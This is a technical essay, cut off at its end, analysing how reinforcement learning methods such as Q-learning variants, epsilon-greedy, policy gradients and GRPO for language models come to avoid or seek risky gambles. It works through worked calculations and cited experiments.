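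Whether optimism or pessimism helps depends on the gamble. When the average reward in state B was −0.1, double Q-learning was the fastest to learn to go right. Lan and colleagues then changed the average to +0.1, which made going left the better choice. Q-learning learned this fastest, while double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. Van Hasselt's proof that double Q-learning eventually finds the best policy doesn't rule out this failure, because it assumes a shrinking step size and unlimited trials.

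Q-learning's overestimation and double Q-learning's underestimation both grow with the number of actions. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested both algorithms in a single state with 20 to 80 actions, whose rewards all averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest estimate was above 0 and double Q-learning's was below it. Both were furthest from 0 with 80 actions. Li and colleagues attribute the underestimate to growing disagreement between double Q-learning's two tables of value estimates.

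Disagreement alone cannot explain it, because van Hasselt's result implies no bias when all actions are equally good and each table is right on average. A likely reason is that the agent stops trying an action after a run of bad luck and so never corrects the low estimate. This could also explain the failure that Lan and colleagues found, but neither group tested this explanation.

Li and colleagues propose a compromise in which one table selects the K highest-rated actions and the other supplies the highest value among them. With K = 1 this is double Q-learning, and with K equal to the number of actions it has the upward bias of Q-learning. On Asterix, one of their test games, the average return was at least 53 per cent higher than with the best existing methods they tried. K has to suit the task because the value that removes the bias depends on the noise and the number of actions.

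### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Lan and colleagues' Maxmin Q-learning keeps N tables of value estimates. For each action, it takes the lowest of the N estimates, then uses the highest of these low estimates in the target. Lan and colleagues derive the average bias for M equally good actions whose errors are spread evenly between −τ and τ. The table shows the bias their formula gives for eight actions with τ = 1 and no discounting (own calculation).

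| Number of tables (N) | Average bias in the target |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Q-learning) | +0.78 |
| 2 | +0.40 |
| 3 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −0.44 |

In practice the tables share the available data, so each table becomes noisier as N grows, and the figures for larger N would be further from 0. The neutral number of tables also depends on the number of actions. With two tables, the bias is −0.07 in a state with two actions and +0.61 in a state with twenty (own calculation). The same learner can therefore avoid uncertain states with few actions and seek out uncertain states with many.

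Lan and colleagues also tested Maxmin Q-learning on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. They added noise to the reward but kept its average at −1 per step. With little noise, the methods performed about equally well. As the noise increased, Q-learning and double Q-learning became much less stable than Maxmin. At a standard deviation of 50, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. Since the average reward stayed the same, the noise alone caused the failure, but the experiment does not show whether the car was seeking or avoiding noisy actions.

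In *Balanced Q-learning*, Karimpanal, Le and colleagues (2021) take a minimum over actions instead of over tables. Their target is a weighted average of the highest and lowest estimates in the next state, with weight w on the highest and 1 − w on the lowest, and the algorithm adjusts w as it learns. They write that it converges to a more risk-averse solution than Q-learning does, and that this solution may not earn the highest average reward.

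Balanced Q-learning produces an aversion to choice spread, the gap between the highest and lowest estimated action values in a state. With w = 0.5 and no discounting, it values the free choice between the two fixed levers, which pay 1 and −1, at 0 instead of 1. If the next state offers only the fair bet, the highest and lowest estimates are the same, so the method does not lower that state's value (own calculation). More data will not remove this aversion as long as w stays below 1, because the algorithm still gives weight to an action that the agent would never choose.

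### Pessimistic critics

Many algorithms for controlling robots divide the agent into an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so it too tends to exploit overestimates. TD3, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, write this minimum in another form:

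min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2

The first term is the average of the critics' estimates, and the second is a penalty equal to half the difference between them. If the critics estimate 8 and 12, the target uses 8, which is their average, 10, minus a penalty of 2. TD3 is therefore averse to uncertainty in its estimates, to the extent that the difference between the critics measures it. Nauman and Cygan contrast this with methods that learn the whole distribution of returns and avoid outcome risk.

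They interpret such pessimism as an exponential utility over the critics' estimates. In their approximation, the certainty equivalent is the average estimate plus β times the variance, with β negative for a risk-averse agent. For estimates of 8 and 12, the variance is 4, so β = −1/2 gives 8, the same as the minimum. But the match depends on how far apart the estimates are. For estimates of 6 and 14, the minimum is 6, but the approximation gives 2. The approximation is also inaccurate at this scale. For 8 and 12, the exact exponential formula gives 8.68, and it equals the minimum only in the limit of infinite risk aversion (own calculation). The exponential interpretation correctly describes TD3 as risk-averse, but TD3 does not behave like an agent with one fixed degree of risk aversion.

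A pessimistic actor avoids actions whose value estimates disagree, which are also the actions it most needs to learn about. Nauman and Cygan's algorithm uses an optimistic actor to explore and a pessimistic one to supply the targets and choose actions during evaluation. The agent can therefore be risk-seeking while it collects data and risk-averse when its designers test it. On 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, the algorithm learned faster and reached better final performance than the methods they compared it with.

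The original jackpot gamble pays 1.5 on average. If two critics both estimate 1.5, the disagreement penalty is zero and the agent takes the gamble despite its large outcome risk. If they estimate 0.6 and 2.4, the agent uses the minimum, 0.6, and takes the sure 1, even though the estimates average 1.5. If both critics have learned only from plays that paid nothing, both may estimate 0, and the agent then refuses the gamble even though the disagreement penalty is zero.

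## How do small samples push a learner towards or away from a gamble?

An agent that stops taking the jackpot gamble after seeing only misses gets no further payoffs to correct its low estimate. This problem usually has the opposite effect to Q-learning's upward bias. It can arise whenever an agent's choices determine what data it gets, whether it estimates the value of each action or adjusts its policy directly.

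### An agent that stops checking

This is how ε-greedy comes to prefer the sure 0 to the fair bet. With probability ε, it picks an action at random; otherwise, it picks the one with the highest average payoff so far. Haupt and Narayanan's proof requires ε to shrink towards 0, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring. The proof covers any number of competing gambles, as long as their payoffs are symmetric and none has a higher average payoff than the sure option.

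The agent's choice depends only on whether the total of the bet's payoffs so far is above or below 0. Each play is equally likely to raise or lower this total. Suppose ε stays at 0.1. While the total is above 0, the agent plays the bet in 95 per cent of rounds, so a run of losses soon brings the total down. Once the total falls below 0, the agent plays the bet in only 5 per cent of rounds, so the total stays low for much longer. In the long run, the total is above 0 about 19 per cent of the time, and the agent plays the bet in about 22 per cent of rounds. With ε at 0.01, it plays the bet in about 7 per cent of rounds (own calculation).

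A small error in the agent's estimate is enough to make it avoid the gamble. With enough exploration the estimate converges on the true average of 0, but at any given moment it is probably slightly below 0. In the earlier example of ten levers, the agent was drawn to the fair bets instead. The results differ because that agent pulled every lever 25 times before choosing, so a low average did not reduce how much data it collected.

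In Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, ε-greedy still avoided the gamble when its payoffs were asymmetric or when both options averaged 0.5 instead of 0. When every option was risky, it preferred the least variable one but did not choose it exclusively. *Learning to deal with risk* reports similar results for simulated learners of a kind that economists use to study repeated choice. On average they chose the safer of two options with the same mean, and did so much more often when the safer option's payoff was certain.

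In another of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the gamble was the better choice. It paid a random amount between −1 and 1.2, with an average of 0.1, compared with a sure 0. ε-greedy must eventually learn to prefer the gamble, but it avoided it for a long time before doing so. The gamble's first payoff is negative 45 per cent of the time. After a negative first payoff, the agent tries the gamble again only when it explores. The agent explored with probability 1/t in round t and chose among three actions, so exploration would lead it to try the gamble only about three times in 10,000 rounds (own calculation).

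Haupt and Narayanan worry about lenders that use such algorithms. Some groups of applicants have more variable credit histories, partly because they have had less access to good credit. A lender that starts rejecting such a group after a few defaults gets no data on whether later applicants from it would have repaid. The lender could therefore keep rejecting the group even if its members are more likely to repay than the applicants it accepts. The simulations do not use lending data, so this example is only an illustration.

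### Two corrections and one overcorrection

The first correction divides each payoff by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing the action that produced it, which gives more weight to payoffs from unlikely actions. Haupt and Narayanan prove that this makes ε-greedy risk-neutral between a sure 0 and a gamble that averages 0, provided exploration shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. In their simulations, the correction failed when exploration shrank faster and when they added a third action with a constant payoff of −1.

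The agent became risk-seeking when Haupt and Narayanan divided by the probability itself, even though this removes the bias from the estimate. The table shows the effect of each weighting on the fair bet if ε stays at 0.1 (own calculation).

| Each payoff divided by | Chance that the bet's total is above 0 | Share of rounds in which the agent plays the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary ε-greedy) | 19% | 22% |
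| square root of the probability | 50% | 50% |
| the probability | 81% | 78% |

These figures come from how fast the total moves on each side of 0. If its standard deviation per round is s₊ while it is above 0 and s₋ while it is below, the long-run chance that it is above 0 is s₋/(s₊ + s₋). In ordinary ε-greedy, the variance per round is 0.95 above 0 and 0.05 below, so the total spends most of its time below 0. Dividing by the square root of the probability makes both variances 1. Dividing by the probability makes them about 1.05 above 0 and 20 below, so the total spends most of its time above 0.

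The weighted total averages exactly 0 in all three cases. In ordinary ε-greedy it is usually a little below 0 and occasionally far above, while with full debiasing it is usually a little above 0 and occasionally far below. The choices of an agent that picks the higher estimate depend on how often the total is above 0, and removing bias does not make this happen half the time.

Haupt and Narayanan's other correction adds a bonus of ρ√(log t / N) to each action's average, where N is the number of times the agent has chosen that action. The bonus grows while the agent isn't choosing the action, so the agent returns to a gamble it abandoned after bad luck. Like K-learning, this method is deliberately optimistic about poorly measured actions. With a large enough ρ, it makes the agent risk-neutral among any number of actions with equal averages. In the simulations, a ρ of 2 was large enough and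 0.02 was too small.

### The policy gradient

Many reinforcement learning methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest value estimate. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992. The agent keeps a score θ for each action and chooses action a with probability

π(a) = exp(θₐ) / Σ_b exp(θ_b)

Suppose it chooses a and receives a reward R. It then updates the scores, with η as the learning rate:

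θₐ ← θₐ + η(1 − π(a))R

θ_b ← θ_b − ηπ(b)R for every other action b

A positive reward makes the chosen action more likely, and a larger reward does so more strongly. On average, the score of action a changes by ηπ(a)(rₐ − r̄), where rₐ is the action's average reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward. This step is η times the policy gradient, the direction in which the policy's average reward rises fastest. *Small steps no more* (2025) explains that each update is an unbiased estimate of this step. The formula doesn't include outcome risk, so the average update is risk-neutral.

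Engineers usually replace the reward R with the advantage, R − b, where b is a baseline. The usual reason is to make the updates less noisy. Subtracting b doesn't change the average update. It lowers an action's score by η(1 − π(a))b when the agent chooses that action and raises it by ηπ(a)b when the agent chooses another, and these amounts cancel when weighted by how often each happens.

### When most runs miss the jackpot

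Suppose the agent chooses the jackpot gamble with probability p, and the baseline equals the sure payoff of 1. Choosing the sure option does not change the scores, because its advantage is 0. A miss has an advantage of −1 and lowers the gamble's score relative to the sure option's by 2η(1 − p). A jackpot has an advantage of 149 and raises that relative score by 149 times as much. The average update favours the gamble because its expected payoff is greater than 1.

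But 32 plays of the gamble contain no jackpot about 72 per cent of the time. If η is 0.1 and p starts at 50 per cent, 32 misses reduce p to about 0.5 per cent. The agent then gambles about once in 210 rounds, so even if p fell no further, the agent would wait more than 20,000 rounds on average for a jackpot. If a jackpot comes during the first 32 plays, p jumps to above 99.99 per cent (own calculation). In most runs, the agent therefore learns to refuse a gamble that it should accept, while in a minority it learns to accept the gamble after a single jackpot. The updates are still unbiased, because the rare large steps towards the gamble outweigh the frequent small steps away from it.

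Averaging the updates from 32 plays before changing the policy doesn't help when the batch contains no jackpot, which happens 72 per cent of the time. Some methods also divide the advantages by the spread of rewards in the batch, which changes how much a jackpot affects the update.

A rare loss has the opposite effect. Suppose a gamble pays 2 with probability 99 in 100 and otherwise loses 148. It averages 0.5, so the agent should take the sure 1. In 72 per cent of runs, the first 32 plays contain no loss, and p rises to about 85 per cent. A loss at that point cuts p to about 7 per cent. But if the first loss comes after 100 wins, it cuts p only from 95 to 80 per cent, because the factor 1 − p has made every update smaller (own calculation). In both examples, the first few plays push the agent towards the gamble if its usual payoff is above the baseline and away from it if the usual payoff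 is below, even though the gamble's average can be on the other side.

A smaller learning rate reduces the role of luck but slows learning. At η = 0.0001, 32 misses lower p only from 50 to 49.9 per cent. At even odds, the gap between the two scores grows by 1 about every 40,000 rounds on average (own calculation).

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied how small the learning rate needs to be, using a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm. With two options whose payoffs have a variance of 1, total losses grow slowly if the learning rate is below the gap between their average payoffs. For the jackpot gamble, with a gap of 0.5 and a variance of 223, this suggests a limit of roughly 0.002 (own calculation).

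Having more options can require a much smaller learning rate. Lattimore gives an example in which two options are almost equally good and many others are much worse. As the policy shifts away from the bad options, the scores of the two good ones rise, and whichever gets ahead by luck pulls further ahead. Unless the learning rate is very small, the algorithm "picks a winner" at random and may stay with the slightly worse option for a very long time. Both good options are equally noisy in this example, so it shows how a lead gained by luck can last, but not whether a riskier option would win more often.

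### What convergence proofs leave open

The agent that has seen 32 misses will eventually learn to gamble. *Small steps no more* proves that the plain policy gradient converges on the best action with probability one at any constant learning rate. The agent never stops trying any action altogether, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Subtracting a constant baseline is the same as lowering every reward by that amount, so the proof also covers the examples above.

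Finding the best option can take a very long time. The paper also reports simulations with four options, with ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. At learning rates of 1 and 10, every run quickly found the best option. At 100, one run was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The payoffs had a standard deviation of only 0.1, less than the 0.15 gap between the best two options, so difficulty telling the options apart does not explain why these runs got stuck.

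The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, as does *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) for the continuous-time version. But Haupt and Narayanan define risk neutrality by what an algorithm does when actions have equal average rewards, so neither proof shows that the policy gradient is risk-neutral in their sense.

Small samples can also push a learner towards a gamble, as a calculation for a choice between a fair bet and a sure 0 suggests. With a baseline of 0, only plays of the bet change the agent's scores. An agent that strongly favours the bet plays it in nearly every round, but each play barely moves the policy, whereas an agent that strongly favours the sure 0 seldom plays the bet but moves much further each time it does. When the probability of playing the bet is 95 per cent, the variance of the change per round is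 19 times smaller than when it is 5 per cent, so the policy stays near the bet for longer. In the limit of very long training, it favours the bet in about two runs out of three (own calculation). On the same choice, ε-greedy ends up with the sure option.

This preference depends on the baseline. If 1 is added to every payoff and the agent uses no baseline, the sure option also changes the scores, and in the same limit the policy favours each option in half of the runs (own calculation). The baseline does not affect the average update, but here it determines whether the agent has a taste for risk. None of the policy-gradient papers discussed here tests this case.

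### Baselines and committal behaviour

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed experimentally that the choice of baseline can change how much an agent explores. If the baseline is lower than most rewards, the agent becomes more likely to repeat nearly every action it tries, even a poor one. It then tends to stick with its early choices, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. If the baseline is higher than most rewards, the agent becomes less likely to repeat the action it just took and keeps trying alternatives.

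Most of the experiments use the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the advantage by the probability of the chosen action. It learns much faster than the plain version when the agent knows the exact gradient. When the agent has to learn from its own samples, this speed can make it settle on a worse action. In one experiment the agent chose between fixed rewards of 1 and 0, with a baseline of −1, so both rewards counted as successes. In 100 runs at each of three learning rates, the agent settled on the reward of 0 in 5, 14 and 22 runs, from the lowest rate to the highest. Because the rewards were fixed, these failures came only from which actions the agent happened to try.

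Another experiment separated this effect from noise in the updates. Three actions paid 1, 0.7 and 0, and the initial policy gave the worst action a probability of about 88 per cent and the best one less than 1 per cent. Chung and colleagues calculated the baseline that minimised the variance of the updates, then raised or lowered it by 0.5. Either change increases the variance by the same amount. All 15 runs with the raised baseline reached the best action, but some runs with the lowered baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the action that paid 0.7.

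The minimum-variance baseline fails because it gives most weight to the rewards of rare actions. If the policy chooses the three actions 30, 69 and 1 per cent of the time, this baseline is about 0.04 (own calculation). The second action's reward of 0.7 is well above that, so choosing this action makes the agent more likely to choose it again. Chung and colleagues prove that the agent can settle on it permanently. They also prove that any baseline between 0.7 and 1 leads the agent to the best action with probability one, even though the updates are noisier. A designer would need to know the two best rewards to set such a baseline.

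In another test, an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 nearby and one worth 1 in the farthest room. Low baselines made its policy predictable sooner and often led to poor results. With the lowest baseline, the average return was about 0 because the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal in time. The agent got higher returns with higher baselines, although its policies did not fully converge on the best route.

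### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into a measure called the committal rate. It describes how fast the probability of choosing any other action shrinks when the agent happens to choose the same action a in every round. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^α over t rounds, the committal rate is α. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate on every worse action is at most 1.

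Two cases show why a committal rate of 1 is the boundary. If the chance of trying something else in round t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of having tried nothing else after T rounds is 1/(T + 1), which approaches 0. If the chance in round t is 1/(t + 1)², the agent has a 50 per cent chance of never trying anything else (own calculation). The plain policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. The natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate, because the chance of trying something else shrinks exponentially.

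Neither Chung and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues measured risk attitude. Chung and colleagues' experiments and Mei and colleagues' theorems use fixed rewards, which Mei and colleagues name as a significant limitation. The claim that committal behaviour produces a preference for safe or risky options is therefore an inference, but the jackpot gamble shows how it could. Without a baseline, a miss pays 0 and changes nothing, while the sure option pays 1 and becomes more likely each time the agent takes it. A natural-policy-gradient agent that starts out equally likely to choose either option, with η = 0.1, will play the gamble about seven times if it sees no jackpot, then never again. About 93 per cent of runs end this way. In the rest, the agent hits a jackpot before it stops gambling and commits to the gamble almost at once (own calculation).

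Early luck is therefore most likely to make a learner settle on the safe option when the gamble's usual payoff is poor and its value comes from rare successes. It is most likely to make the learner settle on the gamble when the usual payoff is good and large losses are rare, or when a rare success comes early. The baseline determines which payoffs count as successes. This may be relevant to another result in *Learning to deal with risk*, where the simulated learners were more risk-averse about gains than about losses. Without a baseline, gains reinforce whatever the learner tries and losses discourage it, although the paper's learners used different update rules.

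### Keeping every option in play

Mei and colleagues suggest training several agents independently and keeping the best. When rewards are fixed, the designer can make failure as unlikely as they want by adding runs. But for the jackpot gamble, ten of the natural-policy-gradient runs above would give only about even odds that at least one agent finds the jackpot (own calculation). The designer would also have to recognise that agent as the best, which is hard because it will probably score 0 in a short test.

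A better baseline can reduce the committal rate to 1. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural policy gradient converges on the best action if the baseline is the policy's average reward. As the agent commits to an action with a fixed reward, this average approaches that reward, so the advantage and the updates shrink. The result extends to random rewards, but then a good action can return a low reward by chance and become less likely, so the learning rate has to adapt to limit the drop. The method assumes that the agent already knows the true average rewards, which it is supposed to learn.

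In one of the paper's simulations, the best action had very noisy rewards. It gave about −2.03 or 3.97 with equal probability, an average of 0.97, while the second-best action averaged 0.95. The policy started with a probability of about 88 per cent on the second-best action and took about 8 million rounds to move away from that action. The best action's rewards had a standard deviation of 3, so the agent would need to play it about 22,500 times before the typical error in its average fell to 0.02, the gap between the two actions (own calculation). The delay therefore reflects the unfavourable start and the small gap as well as the noise, and the experiment had no less noisy version for comparison.

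Chung and colleagues' remedy is to collect data with a separate policy from the one the agent is learning. This second policy gives every action some minimum probability, and the agent divides each update by the probability of the action it chose under that policy. They prove that this leads to the best action with any bounded baseline, even when rewards are random, as long as the minimum probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√t. If the agent always has at least a 5 per cent chance of playing the jackpot gamble, it will see a jackpot at least once every 2,000 rounds on average.

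This proof also assumes a single best action. When averages are equal, dividing by the probability makes the agent risk-seeking, as the same weighting did with ε-greedy. If the data-collecting policy chooses at random one time in ten and the baseline is 0, an agent choosing between a sure 0 and the fair bet will in the long run favour the bet about 81 per cent of the time (own calculation).

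## What does dividing rewards by their spread do to rare large payoffs?

The policy gradient can miss a rare payoff by chance, but its average update still favours the option with the higher average reward. Many engineers who train language models divide rewards by the rewards' standard deviation, which shrinks a rare large payoff when it occurs. The average update can then favour the option with the lower average reward, and longer training doesn't correct this.

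### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a popular method for training language models to reason. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and a checker or a reward model gives each answer a reward. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

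GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The group's mean reward is the baseline. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, multiplying every reward in the group by 1,000 leaves the advantages unchanged. The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and penalises departure from a reference policy, but the calculations below leave both out.

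Suppose one answer earns R and the other G − 1 earn nothing. The mean is R/G and the average squared reward is R²/G, so the variance is R²/G − R²/G², or R²(G − 1)/G². The standard deviation is therefore R√(G − 1)/G, and the winner's advantage is

(R − R/G) / (R√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

The size of the payoff, R, cancels out. In a group of eight answers, the winner's advantage is 2.65 whether it earned 1 or a million, and each of the other seven has an advantage of −0.38 (own calculation).

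### The jackpot gamble in groups of eight

Suppose an agent chooses between the jackpot gamble and the sure 1 with equal probability, and GRPO samples eight choices per group. Let p be the probability of gambling. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so when the policy-gradient update is averaged over the group, the terms in p cancel. Apart from the learning rate, the gamble's score changes by

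push towards the gamble = (sum of the advantages of the choices that gambled) / 8

The sure option's score moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Without the division, the expected push is (1 − 1/8) × p(1 − p) × (1.5 − 1), which is 0.109 at p = 0.5. The factor of 1 − 1/8 appears because each reward is part of the mean it is compared with. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive this factor for any group size and show that GRPO without the division compares options by their expected reward.

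With the division, most of the push comes from groups without a jackpot, which make up 96.1 per cent of all groups (0.995 to the eighth power). If n of the eight choices gambled and all missed, the group contains n payoffs of 0 and 8 − n payoffs of 1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an identity for groups like this, in which every reward is 0 or 1:

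update = σ × (average gradient for answers that earned 1 − average gradient for answers that earned 0)

σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and each gradient is the direction that makes an answer more likely. The sure option earned the 1s, so the push towards the gamble is −σ, or −√(n(8 − n))/8. Without dividing by σ, it would be −σ². For an even split, the division therefore doubles the push away from the gamble, from 0.25 to 0.5.

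If j of the n gambles hit the jackpot, the group's mean is m = (150j + 8 − n)/8, its variance is s² = (22,500j + 8 − n)/8 − m², and the push is (150j − nm)/(8s). For example, with four gambles and one jackpot, the mean is 19.25 and the standard deviation is 49.4. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces the push from 73/8, or 9.1, to 0.18.

The table averages these pushes over all possible groups. A group of eight choices contains n gambles with probability C(8, n)/256, where C(8, n) is the number of ways to pick n choices out of eight. Each gamble has a 1 in 100 chance of a jackpot (own calculation).

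| Groups | Share of all groups | Average push without division | Average push with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jackpot | 96.1% | −0.22 | −0.46 |
| At least one jackpot | 3.9% | +8.13 | +0.16 |
| All groups | 100% | +0.11 | −0.44 |

Jackpots are rare but large enough to outweigh the misses when rewards are not divided by their spread. Dividing by the spread gives a group that contains a jackpot less influence than a group that contains none, so the expected update favours the sure option.

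The expected push is negative for every n from 1 to 7 and zero when all eight choices are the same. GRPO therefore moves the agent away from the gamble on average, whatever the agent's current probability of gambling. A jackpot of a million would raise the gamble's average payoff to 10,000, but the expected push when the agent gambles half the time would still be −0.44 (own calculation).

### Rare losses, fair bets and group size

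Dividing by the spread has the opposite effect on rare losses. The earlier gamble, which pays 2 with probability 99 in 100 and otherwise loses 148, mirrors the jackpot gamble. Subtracting each jackpot payoff from 2 gives this gamble's payoffs and leaves the sure 1 unchanged, so all the pushes change sign. Without the division, the expected push is −0.11, away from a gamble that averages 0.5, less than the sure 1. With the division, it is +0.44, so the agent learns to take the gamble (own calculation).

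For a choice between the fair bet and a sure 0, the expected update is zero with or without dividing rewards by their spread, because gains and losses are symmetric. GRPO therefore has no general aversion to spread in payoffs. It underweights rare extreme payoffs, which makes it risk-averse about jackpots and risk-seeking about rare disasters.

The distortion is clearest in groups of two, where the better answer always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO then uses only the sign of the reward difference and favours answers that win more pairwise comparisons. The jackpot gamble beats the sure 1 in only one comparison out of 100, so GRPO favours the sure 1.

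In very large groups, the measured standard deviation settles at a fixed value for the current policy. Dividing by a fixed positive number doesn't change which option the update favours, so the update again favours the option with the higher average reward. For the jackpot gamble, this takes roughly 800 choices per group when the agent gambles half the time, because almost every group has to contain a jackpot, and it takes even more when the agent gambles less often (own calculation). Groups of eight or 16 are common in practice, according to Bay and Yearick.

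No paper discussed here trains an agent on such a gamble, so the conclusion assumes that expected updates predict where training ends up. An experiment in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supports that assumption, though its rewards did not include rare large payoffs. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, to answer with one of four letters, which had different rewards plus a bonus for variety within the group. When they divided rewards by their spread and used groups of four or eight answers, each letter's final probability was within 0.01 of the value they had calculated.

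The simplest remedy is to leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division by answer length. In the jackpot gamble, Dr. GRPO restores the expected push of +0.11, though an unlucky run may still learn to refuse the gamble.

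### Right-or-wrong rewards

Most work on GRPO concerns mathematics and programming, where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, its rewards have a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, uses these values to write GRPO's advantages as

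√((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one

At p = 0.01, a correct answer has an advantage of 9.9 and a wrong one −0.1. At p = 0.99, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one −9.9 (own calculation). On each question, the division gives more weight to the less common result.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show what this weighting does to the objective. They prove that several algorithms perform gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over questions, where p is the probability of a correct answer to a question and h is an increasing function. The average update on a question is h′(p) times the gradient of p, so the slope h′(p) is the weight the algorithm gives to a small improvement on that question.

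REINFORCE gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0. Its average update is the gradient of p, so h(p) = p.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the correct ones. A fraction p of answers are correct, so averaging over the correct ones divides the gradient of p by p. The result is the gradient of log p, so h(p) = log p.

In GRPO, subtracting the mean leaves the direction of the average update unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation scales the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The result is the gradient of the transform h(p) = 2 arcsin √p. Since p = sin²(h/2), the derivative of p with respect to h is sin(h/2) cos(h/2), which equals √(p(1 − p)), so h′(p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

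The table gives the slope of each transform (own calculation).

| Chance of a correct answer | REINFORCE | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 10.1 |

The logarithm and the arcsine are exact only for very large groups. For smaller groups, Davis and Recht derive the slope as the average of b − a over the possible results of the other answers, where b is the weight a correct answer would receive and a is the weight a wrong answer would receive in the same group. With eight answers per group, the slope at p = 0.01 is only 7.7 for rejection sampling and 2.6 for GRPO (own calculation).

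GRPO's figure is lower because of the same limit that shrank the jackpot. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7, or 2.65, even though Mroueh's formula gives 9.9 for a correct answer at p = 0.01. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that, in groups with both correct and wrong answers, GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers on hard questions and overestimates it on sufficiently easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages but does not remove this bias.

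### Spread across questions

These transforms apply to the probability of success on each question, not to a payoff, although they look like the utility functions that describe attitudes to risk. On a single question, every increasing transform favours the answer more likely to be correct. The jackpot reversal therefore can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards and requires at least three reward levels, such as 0, 1 and 150.

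The curvature of h affects how much an algorithm values spreading success across questions. Suppose one model answers each of two hard questions correctly 20 per cent of the time, while another never answers the first correctly but gets the second right 40 per cent of the time. A user who asks one of the questions at random has the same chance of a correct answer from either model. The models score equally under REINFORCE's objective, but the first model scores higher under the logarithm and under GRPO's arcsine transform, which gives averages of 0.93 and 0.68 (own calculation).

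GRPO favours even success rates on hard questions but uneven ones on easy questions, because its transform bends downwards below 50 per cent and upwards above it. For example, the transformed values average 2.46 for success rates of 60 and 100 per cent and 2.21 for two rates of 80 per cent, while the logarithm still favours the even pair (own calculation).

### When a perfect optimiser would ignore the transform

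Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform over the plain probability. They point out that if a model is flexible enough and training finds the true maximum, the choice of transform makes no difference, because every increasing transform is highest when the model answers every question correctly with probability 1. They compare the debate to an old one about loss functions in classification, where different losses lead to similar classifiers given enough data.

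The objection does not apply to the jackpot gamble, where the division changes which option the updates favour. For right-or-wrong rewards, it fails if the model lacks the capacity to answer every question well. Suppose a small model has to use one strategy for two types of question. Strategy A succeeds 20 per cent of the time on both types, while strategy B never succeeds on the first type and succeeds 44 per cent of the time on the second. REINFORCE favours strategy B because its average success rate is 22 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for A. GRPO favours strategy A because its transform of the success rates averages 0.93 for A and 0.73 for B (own calculation).

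The transform also matters if training stops early. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 questions, each with its own adjustable success probability, so improving on one question never made another worse. They took the starting probabilities from Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems that records how often Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B solves each one. After 150 steps with groups of eight, GRPO had raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the questions to 99 per cent, while Dr. GRPO had reached 88 per cent.

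Part of that gap may come from larger updates. When answers are scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, a group's standard deviation is never above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update at the same learning rate. The shift in emphasis towards very hard and very easy questions was fairly small. Questions with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent accounted for 17.0 per cent of GRPO's total update size and 14.3 per cent of Dr. GRPO's. With very large groups, the figures would be 24.7 and 13.9 per cent.

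Neither method learns from a group in which every answer has the same reward. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen in 44 per cent of groups of eight on Big-Math. Another variant, DAPO, discards such groups and samples replacements. In the simulation it improved fastest on the hardest questions, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

### Amplified noise

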